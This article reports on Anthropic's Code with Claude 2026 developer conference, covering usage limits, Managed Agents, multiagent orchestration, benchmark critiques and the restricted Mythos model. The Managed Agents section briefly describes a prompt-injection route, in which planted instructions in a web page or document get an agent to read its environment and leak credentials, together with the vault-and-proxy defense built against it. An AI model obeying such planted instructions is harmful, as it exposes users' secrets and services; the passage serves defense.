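# Anthropic's Code with Claude 2026 developer conference and its announcements

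## What the conference was and what was new at it

Code with Claude 2026 was a developer conference that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, held in San Francisco on Wednesday, 6 May 2026. A second day, with workshops and founders' talks, followed on 7 May. It was the company's second annual developer conference, intended for software developers, engineers and technical leaders who build with AI. Attendance was free, but Anthropic chose the in-person attendees from applicants. Everyone else could watch the main day by livestream. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits, announced a deal for the computing capacity of a SpaceX data center and launched four features for the agents it hosts, but it released no new model. Much of the rest of the program covered tools customers already had.

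Anthropic launched the Claude 4 model family at the first conference, on 22 May 2025, as the website Doolpa noted in *Anthropic Opens Code with Claude in San Francisco* (2026). Anthropic's (2025) agenda listed Dario Amodei, its chief executive, among the opening speakers. In 2026, product and engineering staff gave the keynote without Amodei, who appeared on stage in the afternoon.

### The basic terms

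Language models take in and produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic bills by the token. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model on general sale at the time of the conference, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a dated log of changes to its developer service. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and by that spring it had reached a million tokens on some Claude models. Anything outside the window, such as last week's conversation, has no effect on the model's output unless software puts it back in.

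An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a command line. A model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps its records. Typically, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model's output names a tool to run, perhaps a test suite. The harness runs the tests, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, until the model's output contains no tool request.

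Anthropic offers agents in two main forms. Claude Code is a coding agent that programmers use from a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or the web. The Claude Platform lets developers build their own software on Claude, using a programming interface called the Claude API. With Claude Managed Agents, which is part of the platform, Anthropic supplies the harness and runs the agents on its own servers, so developers don't have to build a harness themselves. One run of an agent on a job is called a session.

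Both products limit how much a customer may use in a given time. Claude Code has a limit that covers five hours of use, while the API has limits such as the number of tokens per minute. A developer whose agents work for hours can reach these limits long before running out of money, so a change to them could be keynote news.

During the keynote, the software blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Live blog* that some features were in public beta and another in research preview, and he was unsure what the difference was. Both labels are for unfinished products, but a research preview is the earlier, experimental stage. Anthropic warns in its documentation for one such product that its behavior, limits and programming interface may change. A public beta is open to all developers, but access to research previews varies. Developers had to apply for one feature launched on 6 May, while another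 research preview was open to ordinary paying subscribers.

### The program

The keynote began at 9 a.m. and lasted about 50 minutes. All six speakers were senior, though Anthropic's *Opening keynote* (2026) lists five of them as members of technical staff. Ami Vora, who had replaced Mike Krieger as chief product officer earlier in the year, opened with customers' stories and announced the higher limits and the SpaceX deal about 15 minutes in. Dianne Penn, head of product for research, then discussed the state of the models and gave developers some advice. One suggestion was to build things that do not quite work yet, on the assumption that the next model will make them work.

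Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, who head engineering and product for the Claude Platform, introduced the new agent features. They demonstrated them on an imaginary product for landing drones on the moon, with separate agents as commander, detector and navigator. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, went through its versions and recent additions. Boris Cherny, who created and heads Claude Code, finished with a live demonstration in which Claude added refunds to a fictional company's dashboard while other sessions ran.

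Talks and workshops filled the rest of the day, and Anthropic's *Code with Claude San Francisco* (2026) offers 19 recordings. The fullest press account is InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). Customers had a large share of the stage:

- Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, explained how the company keeps down the cost of sending billions of messages to Claude.
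- Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, talked with Jiang about how better models had let Vercel simplify its harness.
- Cognition, Gamma and Harvey, which make a coding agent, a presentation tool and legal software, sent people to a panel on rebuilding a product each time the models improve.
- Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, joined Cherny for a live coding session.

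At one o'clock, Vora spoke with two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who is also its president. They discussed the company's growth, which had far exceeded its plans, and where they expected AI to go next.

Anthropic added the second day, *Code with Claude: Extended*, because far more people had applied than the first day could hold. It was only for independent developers and early-stage founders, and Anthropic invited people who had already applied. Anthropic's *Code with Claude* (2026) describes one stage where founders talked about their bets and their first revenue, and another where builders showed working code. Anthropic adapted the workshops from sessions it uses to train its own technical staff. Participants could launch a first managed agent, give it memory, write evals (automated tests of how well an agent does its job) and then enter their agents in a live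 contest. Anthropic did not stream the day but promised recordings.

### New on 6 May, and already out

Anthropic's own dates show most of what was new at the conference. The release notes list all four agent features under 6 May. The new usage limits took effect the same day, according to the company's post on the limits and the data center, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The launch post for the agent features, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), is now dated 19 May, but that cannot be the launch date because Willison was already writing about three of the four features from the conference room on 6 May.

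Anthropic dates the older items in the release notes and in its posts on Claude Code, including *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and the weekly digest *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). The desktop app redesign appears under 14 April in Anthropic's list of blog posts.

| Presented at the conference | What it is | First shipped (2026) | Status on 6 May |
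|---|---|---|---|
| Higher usage limits | Double the five-hour limit in Claude Code, and higher API limits for Opus models | 6 May | In force |
| SpaceX deal | Use of all the computing capacity of the Colossus 1 data center | 6 May (announced) | Agreement signed |
| Multiagent orchestration | A lead agent hands parts of a job to other agents, its subagents | 6 May, after a research preview | Public beta |
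| Outcomes | A separate model instance, the grader, checks an agent's work against written criteria | 6 May, after a research preview | Public beta |
| Webhooks | Automatic notices to a developer's own software, for example when an agent has finished | 6 May | Public beta |
| Dreaming | A process that reviews past sessions and revises an agent's stored memory | 6 May | Research preview, on request |
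| Memory for Managed Agents | Files that an agent can read and write from one session to the next | 23 April | Public beta |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model for complex reasoning and coding | 16 April | General release |
| Routines | Claude Code jobs that start on a schedule, on an API call or after an event on GitHub | 14 April | Research preview |
| Redesigned desktop app | Version of Claude Code for running several agents side by side | 14 April | Available |
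| Advisor tool | A cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one | 9 April | Public beta |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's hosting service for agents | 8 April | Public beta |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Model for defensive cybersecurity work | 7 April | Research preview, by invitation |
| Auto mode | A classifier takes over the approval of Claude Code's actions from the user | 24 March | Research preview |
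| Automatic fixing of pull requests | Claude repairs proposed code changes that fail their automated checks | 23–27 March | Available on the web |
| Code Review, security reviews, remote control | Checks on code changes, and control of a Claude Code session from a phone | Before the conference | Available |

Outcomes and multiagent orchestration had already been in research preview, according to claudekit's *What's new in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an unofficial summary, and became available to all developers on 6 May. Claudekit also counts memory among that day's promotions, but Anthropic had moved it to public beta two weeks before. The release notes and the launch post both tell developers to request access to dreaming, and Willison found the same condition in the documentation on the morning of 6 May. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026), published six days later, wrongly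 includes dreaming among four features "now available to all developers".

The conference featured so much recent work that people who followed it had trouble telling new launches from demonstrations of existing features. One attendee's unofficial recap, *Code with Claude, relived* (2026), lists routines and automatic fixing of pull requests among its "big announcements", though both had been out for weeks.

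Others complained that there was too little news. Twenty minutes into the keynote, Willison wrote that the only news so far was the SpaceX deal and a figure for the growth of API traffic. *Code with Claude SF 2026* (2026), a same-day article on the training site FindSkill, called the event "more victory lap than launch event". According to the article, the only real novelty was a minor update to Claude Code's command-line version, published overnight.

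The complaint holds for Claude Code. Apart from the higher limits, every feature of it in the table was out before the keynote, and those with a known date had all appeared within the previous seven weeks. It does not hold for the Claude Platform. Willison's remark came a few minutes before Lesse and Jiang went on stage with the new agent features, and the FindSkill article leaves those features out altogether. (It also has Dario Amodei opening the keynote, which neither the official list of speakers nor Willison's notes bear out.)

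Vora told the audience early on that there would be no new model and that the day was about making Anthropic's products work better for them. Willison similarly concluded that the theme was how to use existing models effectively.

### London and Tokyo

Anthropic took the conference to London on 19 May and to Tokyo on 10 June, with an Extended day after each. The event pages agree on these dates, though Anthropic's San Francisco recap lists 20–21 May for London and 5–6 June for Tokyo. Photo captions in BTA's *London Anthropic AI Code with Claude Developer Conference* (2026) confirm the London date, and Shigeoka's *Attended Code w/ Claude Extended in Tokyo* (2026) describes attending the second Tokyo day on 11 June.

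Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude London 2026* (2026) describes two more features that the company announced for Managed Agents in London: self-hosted sandboxes, which let customers run an agent's tools on infrastructure they choose, and MCP tunnels, which connect agents to services inside a private network. The Tokyo talks mostly repeated London's, according to the unofficial notes in *Code with Claude Tokyo 2026* (2026), but the keynote there came hours after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5. The release notes list the model under 9 June because it was still the afternoon of that day in California when the Tokyo keynote began. Under the same date they list scheduled deployments, which let developers have a managed agent start work at set times.

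## Models and the case made from existing ones

Two minutes before Vora ruled out a new model, Willison wrote that he had come to the keynote hoping for new models or features. Others had some reason to hope because of a rumor about "Sonnet 4.8", a name in a file that Anthropic had accidentally published with Claude Code on 31 March. WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 4.8* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, found no other evidence for such a model, and Anthropic had still not released one by 24 May. Anthropic therefore made its case at the keynote with two existing models, the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which very few customers could buy.

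### Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview

Opus 4.7 had been on sale for less than three weeks by the time of the conference. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, it improved on Opus 4.6 most clearly in difficult programming work and could accept images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. The post also admitted that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Axios reported in the headline *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

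The public first heard of Mythos through a leak in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft Anthropic blog post describing a new tier of model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said it had no plans to make it generally available. The reason was the risk of hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Amodeis also discussed this concern on stage at the conference in the afternoon.

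Instead of releasing Mythos widely, Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing. The program had eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. Anthropic also tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training and gave it safeguards that block high-risk requests, so that it could test those safeguards before any wide release of a model like Mythos.

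Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, wrote that "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" had accompanied the April announcement. Vora used one of them in the keynote. Mythos had read the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives details that the keynote left out. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine, and OpenBSD's developers have since repaired it. Finding it took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The discovery is good evidence of progress, because a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. Few developers in the audience could have repeated the search, since they had no access to Mythos.

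### Building for the next model

Penn first argued that models were improving quickly. A year earlier, they could work on a task for minutes, and now many people had them running for hours. Anthropic had shipped eight frontier models in twelve months, and Penn presented Mythos as "the next point on the exponential", according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a machine-made summary of the recording. Penn wanted developers to design for the next model, because a product designed around the current one's weaknesses would soon be out of date. Penn also wanted them to make upgrades easy by keeping the harness simple and automating their evals. Even a prototype that did not quite work was useful, because when a new model made it work, the team would know that it had something to ship.

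Another product manager repeated the advice on harnesses two weeks later in the London keynote, where it is easiest to follow. In the automatic transcript, Sozai's *Code with Claude London 2026* (2026), the speaker warns that a harness, including its instructions, can hold back a smarter model that no longer needs so much help. This happens because developers add an instruction each time the agent fails and rarely remove one.

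Anthropic had run into the problem itself at the launch of Claude 4, according to Sozai's *The capability curve*, a transcript of another London talk. The prompt for Anthropic's own chat application still contained an example of a citation format the application no longer used. Older models had ignored the example, but the new one followed it and produced citations in the wrong format until someone changed a few characters. Customers had similar reasons to cut back. The coding agent Amp simplified its tools when it moved to Opus 4.7, and Vercel relied less on predefined subagents once models could write the intermediate code themselves, as InfoQ reported.

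With automated evals, a team can quickly tell whether a new model is better at the team's particular job, but the evals have to get harder over time. In the capability-curve talk, the speaker described customers who tested a new model on tasks the old one could already do and thought little of the 1% gain. A week later, they found a real improvement on harder tasks. The talk's most striking case for good tests was Bun, a programming tool. Jarred Sumner had Claude rewrite all of it in Rust, a language he didn't know, in about a week. This was possible because Bun's existing tests covered nearly all of its behavior, so Claude could check its own work. Sumner works for Anthropic, and few companies have tests that thorough.

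All this is cheap for a company that already has customers. A team whose product does not yet work has to pay for engineers and tokens while it waits, and it cannot tell from a failing prototype whether success is one model away or four. The panel with Cognition, Gamma and Harvey was less reassuring than it may have looked, because established companies can afford to rebuild their products, and a startup that ran out of money waiting for a better model would not have been on the panel. The model a team is waiting for may also exist but be unavailable to it, as was the case in May 2026 for anyone whose product needed Mythos.

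Even a successful upgrade can create work for developers and raise their bills. Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor, so Anthropic told developers to re-tune their prompts and harnesses. It also split text into tokens differently, so the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Because the price per token was unchanged, input that had cost $5 could now cost $6.75. The model also produced more output tokens at high effort settings. Anthropic's own coding test showed a net improvement in token use, but the company advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

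Automated tests are useful even if the next model is no better. Before Opus 4.7 came out, users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Axios reported that some suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for Mythos, which the company denied. A team with its own automated tests could at least have checked whether its product had gotten worse.

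Developers can make a harness too simple. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits code interpreters, verification and harnesses with much of the recent gain in what AI systems can do. A developer who removes old workarounds may be following Penn's advice well, but one who removes the tests and tools is likely to lose more than they gain from the next model. Anthropic earns money when developers use more of its newest models, so it has a financial interest in advising them to plan around those models.

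### The capability curve

Alex Albert, who heads developer relations at Anthropic, closed the day by comparing Claude models' scores on a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 62% a year earlier, and Opus 4.7 now scored 87%. Albert called this improvement the capability curve and used it to set expectations for the year ahead.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the issue itself. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the issue is gone and everything else still works. The score is the percentage of problems on which all the tests pass.

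The London speaker claimed that models were solving three times more issues than before, but the score rose from 62% to 87%, a factor of 1.4. The failure rate fell to about a third, from 38% to 13%. The two scores also cover slightly different sets of problems. Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 489 problems and later models on all 500, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The 11 extra problems can shift a score by about two points at most, so they cannot explain the rise.

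The rise is hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned its own benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined, including Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for certain tasks, which meant that some of the answers had been in the models' training data.

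About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model could solve none of them without having seen the answers, its highest possible score would be about 84%, and Opus 4.7 was already above that. This ceiling is rough, because OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a lucky guess will sometimes pass. Still, the top of Albert's curve is its least informative part. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed". Epoch's scores also rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, so a higher score does not always come from a better model.

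One of the benchmark's creators took a milder view in a forum thread on Brian Lovin's site, saying that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%, that every benchmark eventually stops being useful, and that harder ones were available. Another participant objected that this did not address OpenAI's complaint about wrong tests and memorized solutions. Thirteen days after Albert's talk, Anthropic's speaker in London said the company no longer used SWE-bench Verified because Mythos Preview had left no room for improvement.

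Most software teams also require more of a change than passing the tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected the original human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models could not revise their work after feedback. Still, a score of 87% does not mean a team could accept 87% of a model's changes.

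METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, fits Penn's argument more closely. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Penn's minutes and hours referred instead to how long an agent runs, which can be much longer than a person would take on the same task. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The range was so wide because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

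By November 2026 METR had harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which supports Penn's view of the pace. At that rate, a team whose product needs a model to handle tasks four times as long as it can now would wait a little over seven months, or two doublings. The model would then succeed at those tasks half the time, which few customers would accept. Marcus makes the same objection to the measure, noting that horizons at 80% success are much shorter.

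### The models that followed

The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, was out by 29 May, when The Information's *Anthropic’s $900B Valuation Beats OpenAI, Claude 4.8 Drops* (2026) discussed it. Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, five weeks after the conference. It belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview but was generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Sonnet 5 was available by early July, according to Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026). Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by October and released Fable 5.2 in November.

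A developer who had left the conference with a prototype slightly too hard for Opus 4.7 therefore had a much stronger model to try within weeks. CodingFleet (2026), a site that tracks coding models, lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.7 but well below the $125 for Mythos Preview. The advice about harnesses also seems to have held up, at least inside Anthropic. In a talk on AI Engineer's site, the Claude Code team discussed Fable and how the team had cut down the product's standing instructions to the model.

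Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

Products often have to do the other kind of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work and found that the models managed much shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest. The length of task that models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on that trend had predicted. Anthropic had not published comparable data, so outsiders could not tell whether Claude did better. For a team deciding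 in May whether to build ahead of the models, later releases most clearly supported doing so for programming work whose results a test could check.

Anthropic most wanted to control the abilities of the model Vora had presented as the sign of progress, and that remained true after a better successor came out. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked requests. Applicants can seek one of three tiers of access, and the members of Project Glasswing moved into the Specialized Access tier.

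## Managed Agents and teams of agents working together

Penn told developers to keep their harnesses simple. Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic released in public beta on 8 April 2026, lets them leave the harness to Anthropic altogether. The multiagent orchestration announced at the conference adds to this service.

### What Anthropic runs

Developers who build an agent on the ordinary Claude API have to supply the harness and find somewhere to run the agent. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the company first offered a partial solution, the Claude Agent SDK. It includes the harness from Claude Code, but developers still have to host their agents.

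To use Managed Agents, a developer first defines an agent by choosing a model, a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and any connections to outside services. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. The developer then defines an environment by specifying its pre-installed software packages and rules for network access. One agent and one environment can serve any number of sessions. Each session gets its own sandbox, an isolated container in which the agent can run commands and edit files. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* also lists web search and page retrieval among the built-in tools.

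The developer's software starts the work by sending the session a message, such as a request to analyze a file of sales figures. Anthropic records this message and every later model call, tool call and result as events. The software receives events as they happen and can send further instructions or interrupt the agent.

This record lets a session survive a crash. In Anthropic's first design, the record, the harness and the sandbox all shared one container, and if that container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble diagnosing failures because the container often held customers' data. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company then separated the three parts. When a sandbox fails now, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a new sandbox. When the harness itself fails, another one reads the record and continues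 from the last event. The record also helps with jobs that are too long for the context window. The harness has to shorten or drop parts of the conversation, but it can retrieve them from the record if the agent needs them later.

The separation also protects passwords and access tokens. In the single container, an attacker who planted instructions in a web page or document could steal them by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps the credentials for MCP services in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a service, a proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor Claude's generated code handles it. An attacker could still try to trick the agent into misusing a service it is allowed to call, but could not simply copy the token.

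Sessions also start faster, because Claude can begin before a sandbox is ready. Anthropic reports that, compared with its own earlier design, the median wait for the first token fell by about 60% and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases fell by more than 90%. A customer whose existing agent never had that startup delay is unlikely to see the same gain.

At launch, Anthropic charged its usual token prices plus $0.08 for each hour a session was actively running. An agent that ran continuously for 30 days would cost $57.60 before tokens, which usually cost much more than that. WaveSpeed cites an example from Anthropic's price documentation in which a one-hour coding session on Opus 4.6, with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, costs about 70 cents, including eight cents for running time.

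Because Anthropic stores the sessions, customers who require it to retain no data could not use the standard service, and the service was not eligible for the agreements that US health privacy law requires. Both restrictions still applied in late November.

### Infrastructure or intelligence

Jess Yan, the product manager for Managed Agents, and Lance Martin, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told the San Francisco audience that infrastructure now limited agents in production more than intelligence did, InfoQ reported. Lesse similarly told Dan Shipper of Every, a media and software company, that developers expect prompts and context to be the hard part but then get stuck on keeping servers running, securing sandboxes, handling dropped connections and storing transcripts.

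When Yan and Martin gave the talk again in London, they cited research that Anthropic had done before the launch. About half of the developers named security, credentials and access as their biggest obstacle to production, and about a third struggled to manage context.

Early customers seem to have saved time. One engineer at the software company Sentry took weeks instead of months to build an agent that writes and submits bug fixes, and the Japanese company Rakuten got each of its specialist agents running within about a week. Marcus Moretti at Every set up a managed agent in an afternoon and put it into service the next day. The company had previously spent months on that kind of infrastructure.

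These accounts measure how soon a team could ship an agent, not how often the agent's work was good enough to use, which depends on the model's intelligence. Better hosting would not have made the AI-written changes that maintainers rejected in METR's study acceptable. Anthropic also sells the infrastructure it describes as the bottleneck.

The harness is harder to assign to either side. Jiang told Shipper that the same model produced "drastically different" results with different harnesses in Anthropic's tests. The right harness also changes from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so the resets became useless. Anthropic can make this kind of correction once for everyone on Managed Agents, while developers with their own harnesses have to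 find the problem themselves.

That convenience makes customers dependent on Anthropic. A managed agent can run only on Claude, and Jiang thought building a general harness, in which any model can replace any other, was a losing strategy. Moretti took two precautions at Every, which keeps its own copy of each agent run and runs the agent's custom tools on its own servers, where the tools can use other companies' models.

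### How a lead agent divides the work

In multiagent orchestration, the developer gives one agent, which Anthropic calls the coordinator or lead agent, a list of other agents it can delegate work to. Each of these subagents has its own model, system prompt, tools and conversation history, so a lead agent on an expensive model can delegate to a subagent on a cheaper one, or the other way around.

All the agents in a session share the same sandbox, files and stored credentials, but each agent can use a service only if its own definition includes it. A developer could give a research subagent access to GitHub, for example, and withhold it from the lead agent. The shared files make it easy to pass on results, but two subagents editing the same file could damage each other's work unless the lead keeps their tasks separate.

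Each agent works in a thread, a separate stream of events within the session. A subagent's thread stays open after the subagent reports, so the lead can ask a follow-up question without explaining the job again. The main thread contains a condensed view that includes when each subagent starts and finishes and any request for a person's permission. To see why a subagent did something, the developer can open its thread or trace the steps in the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers.

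The version that developers got in May had three limits, which Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* sets out:

- Delegation went only one level deep, so a subagent could not hand work to subagents of its own.
- The lead's list could contain at most 20 different agents, although the lead could run several copies of each.
- A session could have at most 25 threads at once. Archiving a finished thread made room for another.

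In its launch post, Anthropic gives the example of investigating a software failure. Suppose customers of an online shop can no longer pay. The lead agent assigns one subagent each to the history of recent releases, the error logs, the performance measurements and the support tickets. If these searches take 4, 10, 6 and 8 minutes, and combining the findings takes 2 minutes, a single agent doing everything in turn would need 30 minutes. Four subagents working at the same time would finish searching in 10 minutes, the length of the slowest search. If the lead agent needs a minute to assign the tasks, the whole investigation takes 13 minutes.

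Running the searches at the same time saves no tokens. If the four sources contain 300,000 tokens of relevant text, either a single agent or a team has to read all of it. The team also needs four sets of instructions and four reports, which might add 10,000 more. A single agent has its own overhead, because the harness sends its growing history to the model again with every call. The team can reduce the bill by using a cheaper model for the easy searches.

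Suppose the log subagent reports that payments began to time out at 14:05, and the release subagent reports that a new version went out at 14:02. The lead can then ask the release subagent what changed. But the lead sees mostly what its subagents include in their reports. If the key evidence was a log warning that looked harmless without the release history, the log subagent may have left it out. A single agent that had read both sources would have been more likely to connect them.

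### The moon landing, Netflix and Spiral

The keynote's moon-landing demonstration was about specialization more than speed. The Commander coordinated the mission, the Detector looked for a landing site and the Navigator worked out a safe descent. The descent depended on the site, so at least part of this work had to happen in order. Willison, who was in the room, admitted he got a little lost and hoped Anthropic would publish detailed notes. The demonstration made the agents' roles clear, but it included no comparison with a single agent doing the whole job.

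Netflix had a more natural use for parallel agents. Its platform team built an agent that analyzes logs from hundreds of software builds. A change at Netflix can affect thousands of applications, so the team wants to find problems that recur across many of them. Subagents read batches of logs in parallel, and the agent reports only the patterns worth acting on. Anthropic published no figures for the time saved, the cost or the share of real problems the agent finds. That share would be especially useful to know, because each subagent may treat a fault that appears only once in its batch as unimportant, even if the fault recurs across batches.

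The best-documented case is Spiral, Every's AI writing tool. Moretti, who runs Spiral, described how it works in Every's *Inside Anthropic's 2026 Developer Conference* (2026). When a user asks for one draft, a single agent on Opus 4.6 Fast handles the whole request. When a user asks for several, a lead agent on Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, hands the writing to several Opus subagents that work in parallel.

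Spiral had previously written its drafts one after another, at 20 to 30 seconds each, so five drafts would have taken 100 to 150 seconds. Five parallel subagents could in theory finish in the time of one draft. Moretti didn't give the new times, but wrote that coordination limited the gain. The cost of requests for several drafts fell by about a third, which Moretti attributed to the cheaper model that now did part of the work.

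Nobody published a measurement of whether the drafts were as good as before. Anthropic's launch post describes Spiral as already grading its drafts with Outcomes, but according to Moretti's account, published the day after the keynote, the grading was still to come. Moretti also found problems harder to trace, since either the lead agent or the writer could now cause a poor draft.

### When one agent does better

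Moretti recommended using several agents only for work that benefits from running in parallel or from a mixture of models, and thought that "a single agent works well" otherwise. Earlier evidence supports this view.

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition who sat on the conference's panel about rebuilding products, had argued against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagined two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that belongs in Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Each makes reasonable choices without access to the other's, and the lead agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

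Teams of agents do better on research tasks. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent on Opus 4 with subagents on Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. But the teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the improvement may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research tasks do.

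*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, keeping tools and token budgets the same to try to remove the effect of using more tokens. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time.

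That last result complicates planning around better models, since each new model lets a single agent do more. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better. Still, when each step in a long job depends on the one before, a second agent has little to do while it waits for the first. A developer can cheaply test whether a team helps by running the same job with one agent and with several, then comparing quality, time and cost.

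### Programs that run many agents

By November 2026, an agent could also organize a team by writing a program, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. Dynamic workflows first appeared in Claude Code as a research preview, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Dynamic Workflows for Parallel Agent Coordination* (2026). There, Claude writes a JavaScript script that starts the subagents and combines their results. In June, AllThings.How reported limits of 16 agents at a time and 1,000 in one run. Anthropic later added workflows to Managed Agents.

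The difference matters in a large job, such as reviewing 200 contracts. A lead agent with ordinary subagents has to hand out each contract and read each report. If each report is 1,000 tokens long, the reports alone take up 200,000 tokens of its context window. With one subagent per contract and at most 25 threads at a time, the lead would also need at least eight batches. In a workflow, the program hands out the contracts and passes results from one agent to the next, leaving the lead agent free to talk to the user or do something else.

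Anthropic's November documentation, *Multiagent orchestration*, recommends workflows for most jobs that need more than one agent. Ordinary subagents are better when the lead agent may need to ask them follow-up questions, which it cannot do with the agents in a workflow.

| | Subagents | Dynamic workflows |
|---|---|---|
| What directs the work | The lead agent, step by step | A program that the lead agent has written |
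| Where the results go | To the lead agent | From agent to agent through the program |
| Follow-up questions | Possible until someone archives the thread | Not possible |
| Session's limit of 25 threads | Applies | Does not apply |

For the contracts, Anthropic suggests having one agent read each document and another check it for anything the first missed. A contract that fails the check goes through the process again. Reviewing 200 contracts therefore takes at least 400 agents, all using tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to tell the lead agent to review one or two contracts by itself. The page has no figures comparing workflows with subagents or a single agent on quality or cost.

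The lead agent decides when to start a workflow, and the platform has no approval step. A developer can use the system prompt to tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for consent, but Anthropic acknowledges that nothing enforces this. Permission rules still apply to the tools that the workflow's agents use. The strongest protection against a large bill is a spending limit for the session, which pauses its workflows when they reach it. The developer has to set that limit when creating the session and cannot add one later.

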